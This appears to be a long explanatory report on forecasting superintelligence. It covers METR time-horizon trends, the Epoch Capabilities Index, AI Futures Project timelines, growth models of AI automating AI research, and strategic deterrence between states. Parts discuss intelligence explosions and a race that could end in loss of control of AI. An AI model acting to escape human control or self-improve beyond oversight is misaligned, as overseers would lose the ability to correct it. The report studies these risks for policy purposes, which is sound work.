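Forecasters who put little trust in surveys can extend a measured trend instead. Many use the time horizons that METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, has published since March 2025. To predict a date for superintelligence from such a trend, they must assume that the trend will continue and that what METR measures leads to superintelligence. The first assumption has held up well so far, but the second is much harder to defend.

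### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. For most of them, it pays skilled professionals to do the task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. An AI agent, a model with tools for jobs such as running code, then attempts each task six times.

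METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results. If t is the length of a task, h is the agent's horizon and b describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, the predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, t/h equals 1 and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance.

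A two-hour horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The chance of success also varies between two-hour tasks and isn't 50% on each one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that the organisation updates with new results, gives GPT-5 as an example. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

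The time a task takes humans is only a proxy for its difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, found that this time predicts fairly well how hard a task is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes. The best models' time horizons passed through that range in 2023 and 2024, so the kink may have distorted the trend in those years.

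### From thirty seconds to a working week

Most of the figures below come from Time Horizon 1.1, the revised set of tasks that METR (2026) released in January. Those for GPT-3.5, o1 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*. OpenAI developed the GPT models and o1, and Anthropic developed the Claude models.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
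|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 4 minutes | 2 to 7 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 3 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
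| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | at least 16 hours | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | |

In March 2026 METR corrected a calculation error, lowering recent values by up to 20%. The January figures for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 are therefore somewhat too high.

The estimated doubling time of the horizon depends on where the trend line starts. METR's January estimates are 196 days (about seven months) for the whole period since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The choice of tasks also matters. With METR's earlier task set, the doubling time since 2023 was 165 days, compared with 131 days after METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and altered 53. METR suspects that the new tasks have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A forecast based on the 89-day figure therefore relies on a short period and one set of tasks.

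By May 2026 the best models could complete nearly all of METR's tasks, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, METR needs many tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of its 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those and estimated the times for the rest. David Rein of METR called the measurement for Claude Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy."

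METR responded with a harder set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays The Information's account that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. This account is second-hand, but it fits the earlier trend. The longer tasks make failures visible again, but METR has estimated how long people would need for them, so the new figures depend more on judgement than the old ones did.

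### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index so that its measure doesn't depend on any one set of tasks. It fits a statistical model to the test results, estimating a capability score for each AI system and, for each benchmark, a difficulty and a slope (how sharply scores rise with capability). This lets Epoch compare systems that never took the same tests, and add harder benchmarks as systems near the maximum score on easier ones. The units are arbitrary, with the scale fixed by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

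Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to iXBT's Russian report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double every 4.3 months at 14 points a year and every 3.7 months at 16.4. The match with METR's figures is weaker evidence than it seems, because the rule was derived from models that METR had measured.

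Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to reading any such index as a speed. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 155 on the index is as large as a rise from 130 to 135. If the index rises by a steady 14 points a year, progress in the ability that people care about could be slowing, steady or accelerating. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model can do real work to an employee's standard. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none of them, including the two at the top of Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

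### When would a month-long horizon arrive?

Suppose the horizon was 16 hours in March 2026, when METR evaluated Claude Mythos Preview. A working month is about 167 hours, or 10.4 times as long, so the horizon would have to double about 3.4 times to reach it.

| Doubling time | Time needed | Date reached |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 10 months | January 2027 |
| 4 months | 14 months | May 2027 |
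| 7 months (trend since 2019) | 24 months | March 2028 |

The timing can be checked against the November results. If GPT-6 Astra had a time horizon of 40 hours in September 2026, it would take about two more doublings to reach a month of work. At 3.6 months each, they would be complete in April 2027. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated that AI would automate many month-long software tasks within five years, so the faster trend would bring their date forward by about three years.

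*The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) contains a more careful version of this exercise, which excludes models with time horizons above 16 hours and resamples the rest 10,000 times to get a range of dates. That range reflects only the variation between models, not the possibility that METR's tasks are unrepresentative or that the trend will speed up or slow down.

An AI system with a month-long horizon would not be superintelligent. It would succeed half the time at well-specified software projects that a skilled contractor new to the job could finish in a month. This would be very valuable to an employer, but it is roughly what competent people already do, and only in software. METR's scale also has no point that marks superintelligence, because it rates tasks by how long they take people, and there is no such time for a task that no person could complete. A government should treat a month-long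 horizon as a sign that software work, including some of the work of building AI, is about to change, and look for other evidence about what comes after.

### How the AI Futures Project turns trends into dates

The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has done the most to supply that missing step. It became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence follows within months.

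Its forecasting model starts with an "automated coder", an AI system good enough that an AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The forecasters decide what time horizon such a system would need, convert that into "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) and estimate when companies will have enough. They then model how automation speeds up research and brings later milestones closer.

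The required horizon is largely a guess. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him and he had cut the 80% horizon he thought necessary from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He had also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Even so, reaching the required horizon by mid-2028 would require the doublings to speed up further. Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of about four hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours is nine doublings away, which at a steady four months each means spring 2029.

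In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead acknowledged in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how much faster engineers work with AI. They estimate how quickly the amount above 1 doubles, so an uplift of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Uplift is closer to what they want to predict, but engineers are poor judges of their own speed.

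The group's latest forecast, from 10 November, is far more dramatic. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. This means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. Three months earlier Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their separate methods for dating its arrival give medians from February 2027 to mid-2028. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will exist before 2028. That would meet the weaker of the two definitions in *Superintelligence Strategy*, though not necessarily the one that says "vastly".

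Most of the change came from one METR report on Anthropic, which estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speed-up. In August, METR's forecasting models had put the chance of this much AI-driven acceleration by November below 4%. A surprise that large is a good reason to revise a forecast, but also to distrust the forecasting model. METR considered any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times plausible, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the prospect of superintelligence in 2027 seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman researcher that year somewhat below 50% and worries that people are treating a possibility as the baseline.

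*AI 2027* has a mixed record. When the group graded its 2025 predictions early the next year, it found that measurable progress had run at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace. In November it calculated that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. On task length, though, the scenario is still too fast. According to Naam, its chart had AI by now completing coding tasks that take people months, whereas METR's latest measurements show tasks of about a week. The claim that AI is ahead of schedule therefore depends on the estimate from inside Anthropic, which outsiders cannot check.

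### Succeeding half the time

Gary Marcus complains in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that 50% success is a low bar, since the main problem with generative AI has been reliability. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives the model's horizon on METR's original tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%. By the formula above, each doubling of a task's length therefore cut the model's odds of success by about a third.

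METR replies that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so it expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. It can't measure a 99% horizon because that would take a great many very short tasks, and a few broken ones would ruin the result. If the rates are similar, a stricter bar delays each milestone without preventing it. Claude Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was 3.4 doublings below its 50% horizon, which is a delay of a little over a year at four months per doubling.

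That delay hardly matters for some uses, such as programming, where a user can run an agent several times and keep the version that passes the tests. It matters more where one failure does lasting damage. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model in which an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task. Under this model, the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so an agent that completes 16-hour tasks half the time would complete only tasks of about 14 minutes or less 99% of the time.

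### Tidy tasks and messy work

METR's tasks have clear instructions, are scored automatically, and don't require working with other people. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin calls them contrived and says METR timed a small and biased sample of people. METR concedes much of this. It has found that agents do worse on messier tasks and worse still when people judge the whole result. It has also found that the times it recorded for people are probably too long, because its contractors don't know the code as well as an employee would.

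In November METR added tasks that need judgement, such as designing new AI evaluations. Its staff found none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and is difficult to use when nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is correct. This difficulty applies to choosing a research direction, which is a large part of what a superhuman researcher would have to do.

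Using data from inside AI companies, Naam calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR-style estimates for the same success rate are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also argues that this gap is growing, which would undermine the forecasts more than its size does. Agents would make up a fixed gap of 33 times, or five doublings, in under two years.

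The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* only partly support him. Between March and October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's curve to each month's results, with three and six hours as the typical task lengths, gives a 50% horizon that grew from just under an hour to almost two and a half hours, doubling about every five months. The 80% horizon grew only from 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are rough, and the 80% figures extrapolate to tasks far shorter than those used to fit the curve. But they suggest that both camps are partly right. OpenAI's agents are improving on long tasks at nearly the pace METR's trend would predict, but they still fail at a persistent share of short ones.

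Part of that share may reflect what people ask for. OpenAI warned that its staff may have changed the tasks they hand over as the models improved, iXBT reports, and harder requests would hide some of the progress. The results also vary with the work, from 79% success at monitoring training runs to 25% at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found comparable exponential trends in self-driving, computer use and other fields, but at very different levels. Progress outside software therefore seems real, but a date calculated from software tasks is likely to be too early for work that depends on judgement.

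### Running costs and limits on compute

A time horizon measures what an agent can do but not what it costs. In July 2026 METR tried to account for cost with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which a person and an AI agent achieve the same improvement. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the test, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which human contributors spend roughly $2,500 of labour on each 1% gain in speed. The expenditure horizons of six models ranged from zero to $3,300. The two best, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved gains of 1% and 1.5%.

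Until recently, agents were the better buy for open-ended research only on small budgets. OpenAI's researchers evidently think agents are now worth spending much more on. In October, the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day at list prices, which would pay for 16 hours of work at METR's assumed rate of $150 an hour. In a staff survey, the median answer was that a team would give up 40% of its people for three months to keep its agents. In any case, high running costs are a better argument against rapid automation of ordinary jobs than against superintelligence, since a government seeking a strategic advantage might pay far more than an employer would.

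Limits on compute could slow the trend. AI companies have improved their models partly by using much more compute each year, and their spending on data centres cannot grow faster than the economy indefinitely. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration, but METR is confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration at Anthropic. METR also saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion because it changed its mind several times during the review.

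Slower growth in compute would push back distant dates far more than near ones. If the doubling time had lengthened from four months to eight in March 2026, the month-long horizon would move from May 2027 to June 2028. The working-year horizon, which is seven doublings from 16 hours, would move from the summer of 2028 to late 2030.

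## Whether AI research by AI would speed the path to superintelligence

People have set the pace of AI progress so far because they have done most of the research. If AI systems take over that work, the trends of the past few years may no longer be a good guide to future progress. The time between AI that matches a good researcher and superintelligence could then be months, or still decades. A government can write its rules as the technology develops if it has decades, but with only months it will have to rely on the laws, inspectors and emergency plans it already has.

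### From Good's machine to a workforce of AI researchers

I. J. Good thought that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo its designers. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces two later versions of the idea. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, described recursive self-improvement as change that increases a system's ability to improve, not just its performance at a task. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber later worked out the mathematics of a "Gödel machine", a program that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved the change will help.

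AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments, and use the results to train the next model. Hendrycks and colleagues call the fully autonomous form of this an intelligence recursion, in which many AIs working as researchers design the next generation together. According to the report of a July 2025 workshop at CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, some observers think the companies are heading towards this, while others regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

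*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) makes the fullest recent case for taking an explosion seriously. The 22 researchers who wrote it include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Microsoft chief scientific officer Eric Horvitz. The last three signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

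They think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. If that happens, "preliminary evidence" suggests that years of progress could fit into months or less. They focus on software because a company can use an improved model for research almost at once, whereas better chips take years of manufacturing and construction. They write that productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. The main text gives no probability for an explosion.

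Good's argument shows that a better machine could design a better machine, but not that each step would take less time than the one before. Newer work tries to fill this gap. If improvements become harder to find faster than the designers become better, progress slows even when machines do all the work. Human research has long had this problem, with computer hardware, agriculture and drug development needing more and more researchers to keep progress at the same rate.

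### A simple growth model

Economists study the problem with a model of innovation that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, measured by how little computing it takes to reach a given capability. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an example of how this changes: between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by a factor of 700. Let R be the research effort. The percentage growth of A per year is then

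growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) describes what extra researchers add. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the pace, and if it is lower, some of the extra effort goes to waste because people duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how fast good ideas run out. If β is 1 and the effort stays the same, every doubling of A halves the growth rate.

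Now suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R is proportional to A and the equation becomes

growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

If λ is greater than β, the growth rate rises as A rises, and progress accelerates. If λ is smaller, progress slows. The table shows one case of each, with λ = 1 and a first doubling that takes 12 months.

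| Doubling of A | Time taken if β = 0.8 | Time taken if β = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 10.4 months | 14.3 months |
| 3rd | 9.1 months | 17 months |
| 5th | 6.9 months | 24 months |
| 10th | 3.4 months | 57 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 24.6 years |

The two worlds are only four months apart after the second doubling, and an observer with noisy data could easily confuse them at that point. By the tenth doubling, the gap is 19 years.

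If β stayed at 0.8 forever, the doubling time would shrink so fast that A would become infinite in under eight years, which is impossible. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the equation assumes every improvement feeds back into research instantly. In reality each cycle of improvement takes time, and growth can't become infinite unless that time rapidly approaches zero. Training a leading model can take three months or more. In the accelerating case above, the eleventh doubling would also take three months, so from about then the equation would overestimate growth, unless companies found ways to upgrade models without retraining them. Ord's argument rules out infinite growth but still allows a great deal of fast progress first, since the software would by then be a thousand times as efficient as at the start.

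### Estimates of the two exponents

Progress accelerates only if the ratio λ/β, which researchers call r, exceeds 1. This ratio is 1.25 in the β = 0.8 case and 0.8 in the β = 1.25 case.

The 22-author paper relies on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who used historical data from three subfields of AI research and got central values of r between 1.2 and 1.9. By the paper's calculation, if r stayed in that range after full automation and nothing else slowed research, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

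That year and a half depends on the starting speed as well as on r. With λ = 1 and software efficiency initially tripling each year, the simple equation gives 1.7 years for progress to reach ten times its starting pace if r is 1.9, and 4.9 years if r is 1.2. If efficiency initially grows tenfold a year, those times fall to 0.8 and 2.3 years.

Cunningham and colleagues use a different method and get a lower figure for r. In a period of steady progress, r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that both have been tripling each year, which makes r exactly 1. If research effort must triple every year to keep efficiency tripling, then after full automation each tripling of efficiency supplies just enough extra effort for the next one, and progress would continue at the same rate.

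But the inputs are very uncertain. The collected estimates of efficiency growth range from 2.5 times a year for the largest training runs to 10 times a year for the whole development process. With effort tripling, r could be anywhere from 0.8 to 2.1, which covers both columns of the table. The tripling of effort is also partly an assumption, made without data on how companies divide their research spending. The two studies are not very independent either, since Whitfill helped write both.

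### Compute for experiments and other bottlenecks

The simple model includes only the thinking that goes into research. Researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which takes a lot of compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments.

In the worst case, research can go no faster than its experiments allow, and the compute for those experiments is fixed. A million more AI researchers would then not speed up research at all. R would stay constant, and even with β at 0.8, each doubling would take 1.74 times as long as the one before. If the first took 12 months, the next two would take about 21 and 36 months.

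A milder assumption is that thinking and experiments contribute equally, so doubling only one raises research effort by about 41% (a factor of the square root of 2). R is then proportional to the square root of A, and progress accelerates only if r is above 2, which is higher than any of Ho and Whitfill's central values. The case for an explosion on a fixed stock of chips therefore depends on both a favourable r and AI researchers who can get by with fewer or smaller experiments.

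Researchers already use small models to predict how large ones will behave, and better researchers might do this more reliably. But a small experiment may reveal little about what works at the largest scale. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for compute, but their results were inconclusive. According to the 22-author paper, the limited data indicate that a software-driven explosion is impossible if experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, and nobody outside the companies knows whether they must.

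The world's stock of chips will not stay fixed. It has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, which helps in both cases. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds a loop through the economy, in which better AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. The paper finds that when research is automated, this loop and the technological one can together offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Because the economic loop runs through investment and construction, it would probably give a state more warning than a loop that runs through software.

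Some tasks may also be hard to automate. If humans still had to do a tenth of the work at their present pace, research could go at most ten times faster, however fast machines did the rest. Davidson and colleagues find that an explosion could still occur in principle if automation of both software and hardware research advanced fast enough, but there is no data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they matter.

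### Ten thousand copies and a tenfold speed-up

*Superintelligence Strategy* illustrates the danger with a hypothetical company that runs 10,000 copies of its AI system, each doing world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, Hendrycks and colleagues write, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

An AI workforce equivalent to a million human researchers is not far-fetched. The 22 authors estimate that a single leading developer's present compute could support the equivalent of several million, if expert-level AI cost about as much to run as today's systems. The tenfold speed-up is an assumption, but it already includes a large discount. If the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers between them, a million would be 200 times as many, and with λ = 1 research would go 200 times faster. For the gain to be only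 tenfold, λ must be about 0.43, which means that most of the added effort is lost to duplication or to waiting for experiments. Nobody has shown that this discount is right, but it is at least cautious.

The "decade in a year" is less cautious. AI has advanced through more compute as well as better software. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and software efficiency about threefold, so software accounts for roughly two fifths of the combined growth, measured in doublings. A workforce of AI researchers can speed up the software part, but it can't quickly add data centres. If software improved ten times as fast while compute grew as before, a year would bring nearly five years of ordinary progress, which is still about as much as separated GPT-3 in 2020 from GPT-5 in 2025. That pace would last a full year only if new ideas did not run out faster than the AI researchers improved,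 which again depends on r.

### What the companies report

The evidence that AI has begun to do this work comes almost entirely from the companies themselves. Anthropic says AI wrote over 80% of its approved code in May 2026, up from a few per cent at the start of 2025. Its broader index, the share of research and development that AI completes with only high-level human supervision, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

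Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so the level is open to question, but the increase is too steep to dismiss. The share of work AI does is not a direct measure of how much it speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work without taking up any of people's time, and people moved all their time to the remaining 74%, they would get at most 35% more done. The gain would be smaller if the AI took the easier part. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest, and notes that many observers see AI picking only the low-hanging fruit. The gain could also exceed 35%, because AI helps with the other 74% too.

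In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people still choose the priorities. The summary of the 22-author paper describes OpenAI's systems as "routinely completing" such tasks. That is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures, in which agents still failed about two thirds of four- to eight-hour tasks in October, and harder still with Ramez Naam's more pessimistic reading of the company's data. A system with that failure rate can still be useful if its work is quick to check, but it is far from being able to run the laboratory.

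OpenAI's researchers have quickly increased their use of agents. A company chart reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily use rising from almost nothing in February to about $150 in June and $600 by late August. By October it had reached $2,400. Willison guesses that a jump in late July came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. These figures measure an input to research, and discoveries may not increase in proportion to spending on agents.

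Measured gains in output are smaller the closer the measure is to actual research. Cunningham and colleagues report that code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic rose about eightfold between 2024 and mid-2026. When Anthropic asked its staff about their own productivity with Claude Mythos Preview, they reported a roughly fourfold gain, and technical workers surveyed by METR reported a gain of 1.4 to 2 times.

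One outside test also assessed the quality of the research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 questions from unpublished research. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both results. The test covered only two cases, and newer models have come out since July, but the failure is consistent with METR's November results on tasks that need judgement.

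### Whether the loop can already sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues combine the estimates into a single test. Better software makes AI more capable, and more capable AI makes research more productive, which leads to better software. Progress accelerates by itself if three numbers multiplied together exceed 1:

1. the return to research, which is r and which they put at 1;
2. the increase in research productivity from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index;
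3. the number of index points that come from a given proportional improvement in software, which they put at 6.5.

With those values, the loop can sustain itself only if each index point raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. The estimated gain since the launch of coding agents, based on engineers' reports of their own speed, is about 9% per point. The loop therefore has a strength of about 0.6, which is too weak to sustain itself.

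A loop with a strength of 0.6 could still more than double the pace of progress without causing an explosion. Each improvement leads to a second one 0.6 times as large, then a third 0.36 times as large, and so on, until the total is about two and a half times the original. If METR's November estimate that the pace has doubled at Anthropic is right, it is strong evidence that the loop exists, but it doesn't show that the loop's strength has passed 1.

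The calculation also doesn't show that the threshold is far off. If r is 1.9, the top of Ho and Whitfill's range, the same 9% gives a strength of 1.1 and the loop is already self-sustaining. The 9% is based on engineers' impressions of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure has been rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. The 22 authors cite an earlier version of this work to support their statement that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold, so the two papers agree more than their tone suggests.

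### Faster AI research and superintelligence

Even a self-sustaining acceleration might stop short of superintelligence, because the loop needs only the abilities that improve AI software. These are mostly abilities that a computer can test quickly and with little computation, such as making code run faster, and a model can practise them millions of times a day. Cunningham and colleagues call such an acceleration "narrow". It might also improve mathematics and programming while medicine or diplomacy lagged for lack of data. In biology, as the 22 authors point out, the feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. However, AI that is superhuman at AI research could look for ways around the shortage of data in such fields.

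An acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model has two steps that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI eliminated that step's compute entirely, efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend on the other step. Some kinds of software also have a limit on how efficient they can become. A program that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, for example, can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress surges and then stalls until AI can help with whatever is limiting it. A state that saw a surge could not be sure whether it was one of these spurts or the start of an explosion.

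### How much warning a state would get

Nobody knows how many doublings of software efficiency lie between AI that matches a good researcher and superintelligence. If it takes ten, the model's estimates range from about one year to almost 25. The short estimate assumes that efficiency at first grows tenfold a year and that r is 1.9, and the long one assumes a first doubling of 12 months and an r of 0.8. Neither allows for bottlenecks in compute or for growth in the number of chips. Economists have barely begun to measure the numbers behind this range, and the published estimates don't show which end is nearer the truth, so a plan that works only at one end is risky.

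Better data would narrow the range more than better theory would. Cunningham and 21 colleagues ask AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are becoming more efficient, how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI agents, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. They also want governments to make this reporting compulsory. They found almost no public data on spending for agents, though OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

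The timing of such reports would also matter. Companies use new models for their own research before releasing them, so a government that watches only public releases would lose part of any warning. In the model's fast case, the last of the ten doublings takes less than a week, so a quarterly report would arrive after several doublings had happened.

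## Deterring a rival from seeking dominance through AI

If the United States or China can't tell whether a surge in its own companies' AI research will last, its rivals will find it even harder to tell. They might still have to decide quickly whether to tolerate the surge, match it or try to stop it. The available advice comes from strategic theory and comparisons with the nuclear age. Analysts can use theory to work out what a threat needs to succeed and to find contradictions in a plan, and they can use history to show that leaders have done something similar before. But they can't use either to reliably estimate how likely a state would be to attack a rival's data centres, because no state has ever been on the verge of superintelligence.

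### The case for winning a race

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for racing in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay of June 2024. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027, and expected superintelligence by the end of the decade. He argued that a lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the US-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He wanted AI companies to guard their secrets from China far more closely, and expected the US government to take charge of the effort to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028.

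Aschenbrenner's case is partly about safety. A country two months ahead of its rival can't stop to fix a dangerous model without risking its lead, but a country two years ahead can. With the longer lead, it could also offer rivals a share of the benefits if they gave up their own projects. Aschenbrenner also had money at stake, having just founded an investment firm focused on AGI.

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first recommendation of its annual report to Congress. The commission's definition of AGI requires AI to outdo the sharpest human minds at every task, which is about as strict as Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine. The commission wanted long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and top priority for AI in defence procurement. The recommendation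 doesn't address how China would respond.

A study described in RAND's newsletter finds that the competition for AGI could be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. "The Manhattan Trap", a paper by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, argues that it is instead a trust dilemma, in which each country would rather hold back as long as it is confident that the other will too. The paper uses game theory to conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war, loss of control and damage to liberal democracy, according to the Washington Examiner's *Mutually assured malfunction and the new AI cold war*.

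Better information about the rival can end a race that is a trust dilemma, but not one that is a prisoner's dilemma, because then each side would race even if it knew that the other had stopped. Which dilemma applies depends largely on how dangerous a government thinks its own project is. If it thinks that winning would probably mean losing control of the AI, it has no reason to race alone.

### Four steps from a bid to a threat

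Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to stop a race before anyone wins it, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, by Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a US think tank, separates two claims that readers have often confused: that states will behave this way, and that governments should encourage them to. Even if the first claim is true, the second could be bad advice.

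The threat can work only if rivals can see a bid for dominance. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that they can. The most advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to build underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and intelligence agencies spy on their rivals' technology anyway.

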